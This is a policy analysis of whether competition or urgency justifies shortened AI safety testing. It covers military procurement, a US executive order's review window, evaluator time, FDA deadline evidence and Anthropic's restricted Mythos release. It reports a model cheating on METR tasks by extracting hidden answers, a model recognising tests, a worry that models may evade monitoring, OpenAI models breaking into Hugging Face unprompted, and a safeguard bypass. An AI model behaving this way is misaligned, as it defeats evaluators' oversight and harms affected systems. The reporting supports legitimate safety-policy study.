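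| Search for alternatives | No adequate, approved and available alternative | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Time limit | Until the EUA declaration ends | A limited period while the company completes its assessment | None, but yearly certification | None stated |
| Publication | Notice of each authorization, with reasons | None stated; authority informs the Commission and member states | Public summary, where the law allows | None stated |
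| Revocation | If the product no longer meets the criteria, or for public health or safety | If the Commission finds the authorization unjustified | At any time | None stated |

The most important gap, in the row on alternatives, is that none of the AI exceptions requires officials to consider whether something already available would do the job, such as the nurses' points score or more call-centre staff. Under M-25-21, the impact assessment compares the AI with the agency's existing process, but the chief AI officer can waive that assessment too.

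None of the exemptions in the table has a fixed expiry date, and only Article 46 requires anyone to finish the postponed evaluation. In that respect it is stronger than the EUA, which let companies sell COVID-19 tests for years without completing the studies for full authorization. But "undue delay" is open to argument, so a company that makes slow progress on its assessment could still keep its permission for a long time.

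None of the AI exceptions covers the public release of a frontier model. Article 46 applies to high-risk systems, while the EU's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models come from a different part of the Act. M-25-21 covers only agencies' own use of AI. No US federal law requires developers to test a frontier model before releasing it to the public, so officials have no such requirement to waive, and the developer alone decides whether urgency justifies less testing.

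## Does competition justify shorter testing of AI models?

The US has no federal minimum for testing, so a developer can shorten its tests whenever a competitor seems close. Governments are under similar pressure when they buy AI for their armed forces. In the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War 2026). Alignment means getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it intend.

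There is a serious argument for shorter testing. An army that adopts a useful technology late may lose battles and lives, and those deaths matter as much as deaths caused by a faulty system. Commercial models also improve so quickly that a model tested for a year could be obsolete, and worse than the enemy's, by the time troops receive it. If the enemy gets far enough ahead, there may be no time to catch up. Under the earlier rule, the irreversible harm from waiting would then have to be weighed against *K*.

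Hegseth ordered officials to get the newest commercial models to the department within 30 days of public release, and to make this a primary criterion when buying models. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't set by statute. His list of "blockers" includes testing and certification, security approvals, data-sharing rules, contracting and hiring. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

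Some of these changes need not reduce safety. If one office accepts a security approval that another has already granted, troops get the software sooner without anyone skipping a check. The 30-day target also starts at public release, after the developer has finished its own tests. Ordinary users may expose more faults during that month, as they did within days of the GPT-4o update. But one of the strategy's projects would use AI agents for tasks ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A month of public use would reveal little about how a model performs these tasks, because ordinary users don't do them.

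The bigger problem is that Hegseth settles the comparison for every system with one sentence. In the earlier example, the better choice changed with *D* and *K* even though the need stayed the same. A tool that drafts emails would probably pass that comparison after very little testing, while an agent that helps choose targets might fail it even in the middle of a war. The strategy also requires monthly measures of how fast projects deploy, as well as measures of how much people use AI systems and what the systems contribute to missions. It doesn't require a count of errors or accidents, so senior officials will hear about a slow project sooner than an unsafe one.

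Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, objects that the strategy turns safeguards from a baseline into negotiable exceptions. She also points out that retirements, buyouts and job cuts are shrinking the workforce that buys and oversees these systems. Officials need more expertise to decide which tests are safe to skip than to follow a rule that requires all of them, but the Pentagon has given them more discretion while losing people who could use it well. The board can't waive the federal law that requires realistic testing of major weapons programmes before full production, but that requirement doesn't apply to a chatbot licence.

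### How a 90-day review became a 30-day one

Rivalry with China also affected how long the US government gets to examine new models. In May 2026 the White House drafted an executive order under which developers would give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* includes the full draft, which allowed up to 90 days. Some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days, according to Gold and Holmes in *White House postpones executive order on AI*.

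President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony that day, saying the United States was leading China and that the order "could've been a blocker". David Sacks, formerly the White House AI czar and still an adviser, had reportedly told him the night before that a federal review could slow innovation and give China an edge. On 2 June Trump signed a version that allowed up to 30 days.

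Accounts differ on whether the rejected draft was mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a 90-day mandatory review, and Quartz (2026) also reported that the draft would have required developers to give access. But the draft text that Gizmodo published describes the framework as voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing in the same words as the signed order. The confusion may come from the negotiations, since Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said some participants had pushed for a mandatory framework. BGR, a lobbying firm, found only two notable differences between the draft and the signed order: the length of the review and a formal role for the commerce secretary.

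Under the signed order, reproduced in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government's 30 days with a model end when the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", a selected group with early access. The public may get the model later still. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a company that gave the government two days would be within the order's terms.

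Reviewing each AI model for 90 days instead of 30 could shorten the United States' lead by 60 days, but the delay wouldn't grow with each new model. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months and submits each one for a 90-day review. Its engineers can work on the next model during the review, so the company still releases a model every three months, each 90 days later than it would have without the review. Cutting the review to 30 days would bring every release forward by the same 60 days.

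The delay could still matter if a rival were only two months behind, and the company would lose sales and user feedback in the meantime. But a longer review delays the release of new models much more than it slows research. Anyone who says a longer review would forfeit a national lead needs to estimate its size and explain how a later release would reduce it. Neither Trump nor Sacks is reported to have done so.

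Another reason for a shorter window was unrelated to competition with China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports a concern that companies might be unable to share a model with allied countries while the US government had it. If so, a 90-day US review could have delayed or prevented allies' safety tests, and a shorter one might have led to more testing overall.

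It is hard to know how the arrangement works in practice. The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but wouldn't disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order also classifies the method for deciding which models it covers. Leading AI companies agreed to the framework at a meeting that week, Fortune (2026) reported. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system.

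OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to a small group in June and planned a general release in the following weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company started with this limited preview at the government's request. OpenAI had as much reason as anyone to fear its competitors, but it accepted a delay of weeks that no law required.

### How long outside testers get

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarizes an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The newspaper spoke to eight people who tested OpenAI's models, both staff and outsiders. GPT-4 had six months of tests before its release in 2023, while some testers of the o3 model had less than a week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes one tester who called this "reckless".

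One way to test a model for biological risk is to fine-tune it, or train it further on specialist material, to see how much it could help a determined attacker. This takes custom data and outside experts. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had done such tests only on older and less capable models. A former employee also criticized the company for testing "checkpoints", versions of a model from before training ends, and then releasing a later version.

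OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no common standard requires fine-tuning tests, and said it was open about its methods.

Automation is a good reason to shorten testing when the tests already exist. If software can run in two days the tests that took people two months in 2023, a shorter period may lose nothing. Automation is a weaker reason when it comes to dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Someone who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months, as TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) also reports. Testers with three weeks would have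 missed them unless they had worked much faster or had known where to look.

The change from months to days didn't apply to everyone either. METR had three weeks with o3, according to The Decoder, and four weeks with GPT-5 later that year. For 2026 the information is patchier, partly because testers don't always publish how long they had:

| Model | Released | Time for outside testers | What remained unsettled |
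|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | METR had three weeks, some others less than a week | How well it would perform with better tools |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR had four weeks | Alignment and misuse, which METR did not assess |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Days | How it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026, as a preview | Not published | How capable it is at long tasks |

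METR tested o3 with only simple supporting software and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. A rushed test can miss an ability because the testers haven't yet found the instructions and tools that bring it out.

Claude Opus 4.6 often recognized when it was being tested, so Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, learned little about the model's alignment. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use, and finding out requires further experiments that take more than a few days.

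Cheating was another problem when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

METR estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if attempts that involved cheating were left out. METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol probably wasn't far beyond other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI had supplied.

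More time would have solved only part of this. METR could have repaired the tasks that Sol exploited and run them again. But it also worried that future models might appear better behaved because they had learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR wrote that ordinary testing before release can't rule this out, because the check requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Extra testing time without that access might not help.

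Calendar days also don't measure testing very well. Axios reports that some testers share a single connection to the model with other organisations and soon reach its usage limit. A developer in a hurry could make up for some of the lost time by raising that limit, without delaying the launch. Hard tests also cost money. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked to build a cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the other bidders.

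The pace of releases is still rising. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* quotes a July 2026 memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that "release cycles have come down greatly" and that the demands on safety kept increasing. If a company releases twice as many models with the same number of testers, each model gets half as much of their attention, even if the official testing period stays the same.

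### What deadlines did to drug reviews

Nobody has yet compared the safety records of many AI models that were tested for a long time with those of many that were tested briefly. Medicine offers a partial substitute. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies and in return set it review deadlines of six months for urgent drugs and twelve months, later ten, for most others. The FDA had to meet these deadlines for nine out of ten applications or risk losing the fees that paid many of its reviewers.

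In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that 14% of drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as serious if the drug left the market for safety reasons or got a "black box" warning, the agency's most prominent kind.

The FDA found errors in the data used by Carpenter and his colleagues. Carpenter admitted that they had left out four or five warnings, but said the agency's own records had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a serious problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The correction reduced the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. At the lower rate, about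 4 of the 88 drugs would have had a serious problem, but about 13 did.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a later analysis of drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, found a similar result. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Withdrawals are rare, so the second figure is probably less reliable.

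They also showed that the deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions. An urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, just before its deadline, as in the fourth. Before the deadlines existed, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth.

The link between the deadlines and later problems remained when the team compared drugs approved after similar lengths of review before and after 1992. If the drugs that took until the deadline had more problems only because they were difficult cases, drugs that took as long before 1992 should have had more problems too. The team suspects that the damage occurs in the final stage, when officials settle the warnings on the label and plan how to manage a drug's risks.

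Carpenter and colleagues explain why an agency might accept that damage. Everybody can see when it misses a deadline, and the penalty is quick and certain, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. A manager at an AI company faces much the same choice in the week before an announced launch. Informal deadlines can have the same effect as those set by a legislature. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, almost 19% of drug approvals fall in December, more than double the average for other months, and drugs approved just before such informal deadlines have been linked to more hospitalizations and deaths.

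The comparison with AI is loose, because even a rushed drug review followed years of trials and lasted months, and a developer can correct a hosted model much faster than a company can recall a pill. The deadlines may also have done more good than harm, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, because patients got effective drugs sooner and the fees paid for more reviewers. The study is better evidence against fixing a review's end date in advance than against quick reviews in general. If testers report a worrying result three days before a launch, the company should be able to delay the launch.

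### Safeguards that depend on a rival

Some developers have written competition into their safety policies. OpenAI's policy is its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a dangerous level of capability. The company published a new version days after the *Financial Times* report, and METR was still applying that version in June 2026. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in some area if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first:

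- confirm rigorously that this has happened
- judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim

The reasoning is about marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds. Suppose a rival's unprotected model would enable 10 serious attacks a year, and a second unprotected model would raise the total to 11 because most attackers need only one model. Strong safeguards on the second model would prevent one attack a year, compared with 10 if the rival had never released its model. The safeguards would still block some legitimate users, so a developer might reasonably relax them.

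But the calculation works only if the two models are dangerous in the same ways. The second might help with an attack that the first can't, and only testing can reveal that. So a rival's release can justify weaker safeguards, but never less testing. If anything, a developer that wants to use the clause needs to do more testing, because it has to examine the rival's model as well as its own.

Requiring a developer to remain more protective than its rival may not stop safeguards from gradually weakening. Suppose one developer's safeguards block half of all dangerous requests. A second, which had been blocking 99%, could drop to 60% and still be the more careful of the two. A third could then cite the other two to justify dropping to 65%. The least careful developer would roughly determine how careful the others were. Each developer also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, although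 a public announcement at least lets outsiders challenge the decision.

Other companies have made similar reservations. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 treats some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do much less good if only one company adopts them, and warns that Google's own adoption may depend on what others do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, partly on the reasoning that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. Even if these companies are right about the danger of acting alone, their policies protect the public least when competition is fiercest and shortcuts are most tempting.

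### Is a race an emergency?

Hegseth's strategy describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future", so an exception for the race, unlike one for an outbreak, would have no natural end. Even the COVID-19 test authorizations outlived their emergency by years. A permanent need for speed is better treated as an argument about what the ordinary standard should be. If the Pentagon thinks its normal tests take too long for software that changes every few months, it can redesign them, publish what it reasonably can and apply the new standard consistently. It would then have to defend that standard on its merits, which it can avoid doing while it justifies each shortcut as urgent.

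Competition also creates more of the urgency it is supposed to justify. Suppose two developers each have six weeks of tests left. A company that gets a six-week head start gains 30, and its rival loses 30. Skipping the tests causes an expected harm of 20, of which 5 falls on the company that skipped them, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation, and 15 falls on the public.

| | Company A | Company B | The public |
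|---|---|---|---|
| Both finish testing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A skips the tests | +25 | −30 | −15 |
| Both skip the tests | −5 | −5 | −30 |

Whatever company B does, company A is better off skipping the tests. If B finishes testing, A gains 25 instead of nothing, and if B doesn't, A loses 5 instead of 30. B is in the same position, so both skip the tests, and each could truthfully say that its rival's haste had left it no choice. Neither then has a head start, both are worse off than if they had finished testing, and the public bears most of the harm.

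The table also shows why a company's willingness to take the risk is weak evidence that the risk is worth taking. A benefits greatly from skipping the tests while B completes them, but A's gain is mostly B's loss, and the total is −20 once everyone's losses are counted. Unlike the hospital's patients, the people at risk here may get none of the benefit, much of which goes to shareholders and customers.

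#### Falling behind may itself be dangerous

The example assumes that the public doesn't care which company leads, but it might care a great deal. If B would use its lead to attack other countries, or would release a far more dangerous model, people outside both companies could benefit from A's haste. For that to happen in the example, A's lead would have to be worth more than 20 to them.

Shorter testing could give A a useful lead over its rival B, and this is the best reason for treating some races as emergencies. But the benefit disappears if B skips its tests in response, because A then gets no lead. It also shrinks if A's lead depends more on research, chips or talented staff than on when it launches. A hurried release could even help B if it let B steal the model or copy its methods. The argument is most convincing when an identified opponent is about to use a particular capability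 and a particular system would counter it in time. That might be true for a military unit facing a new kind of drone attack, but a general wish to stay ahead of China doesn't qualify.

A common testing period would remove much of the pressure American companies put on each other to shorten their tests, because it would delay each of them equally. It would not slow Chinese developers, so Sacks's objection can't simply be dismissed. But rivalry with China doesn't justify shorter tests when two American companies are shortening them mainly because of each other.

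#### Early release brings learning

OpenAI argues that nobody can foresee every problem from theory alone. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's strategy of iterative deployment, which is to release systems in small steps and learn from how people use them. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o supports part of this reasoning. None of the tests required for release measured how much the updated model flattered people, but users noticed the flattery within a weekend.

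But learning from public use also takes time. If a company replaces a model after two months, what it discovers in the second month may come too late to change the successor, which is already close to release. Faster releases produce more observations but leave less time to act on them. Public use is also a poor way to learn about harms that victims can't trace to a model or that nobody can undo. A company that wants to learn quickly can start releasing a model gradually before it finishes testing. Iterative deployment is a good reason to do that, but it doesn't justify giving the model to hundreds of millions of people in the first week.

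#### Unreleased models carry risks too

An AI model can do harm before its developer releases it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during the company's safety tests and without human direction. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable and misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. Waiting therefore carries a risk that the earlier rule leaves out. If an extra month of tests means another month in which the model might escape its restrictions or staff might misuse it, the tests have to prevent enough harm to outweigh that risk.

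But releasing a model doesn't remove these dangers, and it also gives millions of outsiders access. METR instead responds to the same risks by recommending that developers test for dangerous capabilities before staff start to use a model widely. It also wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to tell the public about dangerous capabilities in unreleased models.

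Earlier testing would also reduce the conflict between testing and competition, since tests run during training delay the launch little or not at all. A final check would still be necessary because a model may gain abilities late in training, and the criticism of OpenAI's checkpoints applies here too. But testers who had already studied several earlier versions could focus mainly on what had changed. A developer that first brings in outside testers a week before launch is responsible for much of its own time shortage, whatever its rivals are doing.

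## Should defenders get a dangerous model before testing is complete?

Software security comes closer than most races to being an emergency. AI models can now find flaws in widely used software and write exploits, programs that use those flaws to break in. Banks, hospitals and power companies want to fix the flaws before attackers get an equally good model. In April 2026 Anthropic had such a model but lacked safeguards that would reliably stop people from misusing it, so it gave the model only to selected defenders.

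### What the defenders received

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

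Eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, got access to the model, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks.

Those given the model were to use it for defensive work and share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. The company offered up to $100 million in credits for running the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Much of the world's shared software is open source and often maintained by volunteers, so far less money went to the people who would have to fix many of the flaws than to finding them.

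### What had been tested

Anthropic had tested the model's abilities in some depth. It published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

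The institute also found at first that the model couldn't complete a second simulation, which focused on industrial equipment. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early tests used a weaker version from before training ended. The version that partners received completed the second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who judged the partners' model by the first published result would have underestimated it, the danger that critics of OpenAI's "checkpoint" testing had described.

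Mythos Preview lacked protection against misuse. Anthropic said it did not intend to make the model generally available, and planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

### More flaws than anyone could fix

Anthropic's first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 22 May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

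Fixing open-source software went much more slowly. Outside security firms checked many of the findings before Anthropic reported them, and over 90% of the serious ones checked by May were real. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. The May figures below come from a security mailing list message archived by Openwall (2026), and the later ones from Anthropic (2026).

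| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week between the two dates. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The situation is probably somewhat better than this, since Anthropic misses some patches, and some reports may be false alarms or concern flaws that hardly matter.

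Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It publishes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that lets anyone check later that the company hasn't altered the details. But a hash doesn't show whether a flaw is serious, so outsiders must wait to judge most of the results.

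Companies fixed their own code much faster than open-source maintainers did. Customers of Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells, used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, more than three times as many as the maintainers had patched by November. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy.

### How much did defenders need this model?

In the earlier rule, *b* counts only benefits that people would not have had anyway. Here that means fixes that defenders could not have made with the models already on sale.

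Epoch AI separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for extensive searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

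The case for early access is weaker because Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in writing exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. Exploits still help defenders, because a working one proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages for defenders were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Both save time for the people who check reports, who are in short supply.

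In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Fixes made after that would come too late to give defenders a head start, so the value of early access depended on how many flaws people could patch in those months. For open-source software, that number was small.

### From selected partners to everyone

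On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In the same announcement, it wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called its new safeguards strong enough.

Anthropic built the safeguards around classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. If a request concerned hacking or most areas of biology and chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Partners could use Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards.

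Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a range of dangerous behaviour, and found none. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test, which suggests that it might have found one with more time.

Anthropic admitted that it had made the classifiers overly broad so that it could release the model quickly. This is a reasonable way to save time. Working out exactly which biology questions are dangerous could take months, whereas blocking nearly all biology questions takes much less testing. The block mainly harms users with harmless questions, and the developer can narrow it later. But a broad block only works if people can't get around it, so the developer still has to finish testing for jailbreaks.

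On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had used it to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

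Anthropic later found that weaker models could do the same things, and argued that the finding didn't justify a recall. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. There were about 100 of them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

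Defenders lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks because of a weakness in the safeguards of Fable, a product meant for other people. The order didn't cover Mythos Preview, so some defenders may have been able to go back to it. Defenders who rely on early access need a fallback, just as the hospital's nurses need their points score.

### Who decides which defenders to trust?

Anthropic chose its first partners itself. Executive Order 14409, the June order behind the voluntary 30-day review, also lets the government take part in such choices. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) first consults other officials and decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on a classified test of its hacking ability. Developers can then work with the government to select "trusted partners" who get the model before general release. The aim is to make critical infrastructure more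 secure.

The government tried something similar before it had worked out the details. On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go to a short list of trusted partners first. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy.

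OpenAI agreed. The request came 12 days after the government had forced a competitor's newest models offline, so OpenAI had reason to think refusing might harm it. If officials approve each customer and a developer can't comfortably refuse, the arrangement works much like a licence, but without the published rules and appeals that a licensing law would normally include.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the unpublished framework that the White House completed in August as a set of voluntary tests of what a model could do in an attack. It reports that talks about the next steps were still under way. Lawmakers criticized the government's approach as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

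In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026), Mingyan Liu criticizes both parts of the arrangement. There are no public criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can check whether an organisation should be one. The NSA's director helps set the test and also decides which models meet its threshold, so there is no outside expert to catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish the criteria for partners.

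The second proposal is easier to accept in full. Officials have reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them. An outside assessor with security clearance could check the test without publishing it, though this would take some time. The criteria for partners need much less secrecy. Officials could say publicly that a partner must maintain software that many people depend on, have staff who can fix it, and protect its access to the model.

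### Does restricted access lower the standard?

Giving a model to only a few trusted users can substitute for a missing safeguard or simply relax the standard, depending on which work is unfinished. With Mythos Preview, the unfinished work was mainly on safeguards against misuse. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, calls the arrangement a differential access program. Choosing users who are unlikely to misuse the model prevents much of the misuse that classifiers would otherwise have to block, so for this risk Anthropic replaced one safeguard with another.

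The replacement wouldn't work if the unfinished tests concerned the model's own behaviour. A model can take an action nobody asked for even when its users, such as a bank's security team, have only good intentions. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July without a malicious user directing them. An unrequested action could do more harm at a trusted partner, because the model may be working on systems that millions of people depend on. A developer should therefore finish those tests before any partner connects the model to a live system, or let partners use it only on isolated copies of their systems.

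Developers also can't postpone testing a model's abilities, since the results determine how tightly to restrict access. If testers underestimate a model, the developer may give it to too many people.

### Leaks and favourites

Adding partners helps more defenders but also gives thieves more targets. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance in a year that a thief or a dishonest employee misuses its access, independently of the others. The chance of at least one misuse that year is about 40% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200, roughly the number after the June expansion.

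A stolen login does less lasting harm than stolen weights, because the developer can close the account as soon as it notices the misuse. Anthropic stores Mythos customers' requests and the model's responses for 30 days to help detect misuse. But according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic lets some security customers keep an existing exemption from data storage for now, which leaves fewer records to search if somebody misuses one of their accounts. The findings can also leak, and a thief with a list of the 4,458 open-source flaws not known to be patched wouldn't need the model to find them.

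Early access also brings a commercial advantage, since a security company with Mythos Preview could offer its customers something that its competitors couldn't. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all launch partners, also sell access to Anthropic's models. This doesn't show that Anthropic chose them improperly, since they maintain software that billions of people use, but a company left out has no published standard to appeal to. Anthropic has since made the process more open by launching a three-tier programme in October, through which security teams can apply for the level of access they need.

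Smaller and less commercial operators were less well represented at first. Anthropic acknowledged in June that its first group had too few members from power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, an attack could affect more than 100 million people, a measure that favours large organisations. The executive order does tell officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

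A rural hospital might not gain much from using the model. It buys most of its software and usually can't rewrite it, so it depends on suppliers to fix flaws. Giving those suppliers early access, as Anthropic did with many of its new partners, may protect the hospital better than giving the hospital access. But the hospital still has to install the fixes, and attackers can use each fix to find the flaw. A hospital that takes months to install a fix may be in more danger than it was before the supplier released the fix.

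### Patches released in a hurry

A patch is new software too, and it can break the system it is meant to protect. In its May report, Anthropic advised organisations to spend less time testing patches. Early access to an AI model can therefore create pressure to shorten patch testing as well, which is done by people who never had the model.

The risk became much more visible in November 2026, when outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA within about a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that organisations are racing to patch flaws found by AI tools, and that this can cause new glitches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo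 Upgrades* (2026) reports that he also told Americans to expect more outages as companies and agencies upgrade old systems.

The NSA's classified internal network went down on 17 November. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) cites a report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress much the same about the wider run of outages. The evidence for that broader claim is weaker. The Trump administration said it had no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and Microsoft said its own did not stem from AI. Clayton's account also does not show that Mythos found the flaws the NSA was patching.

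Waiting for full tests can also be dangerous. The journalist Nicole Perlroth, quoted by McAfee, put the average time before attackers exploit a flaw at minus seven days, which means they often strike before a fix is available. If a flaw is already under attack, a delay of several weeks could easily do more harm than a faulty patch. Former security officials warn that speed raises the risk of downtime if people are careless, though they don't object to speed itself (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

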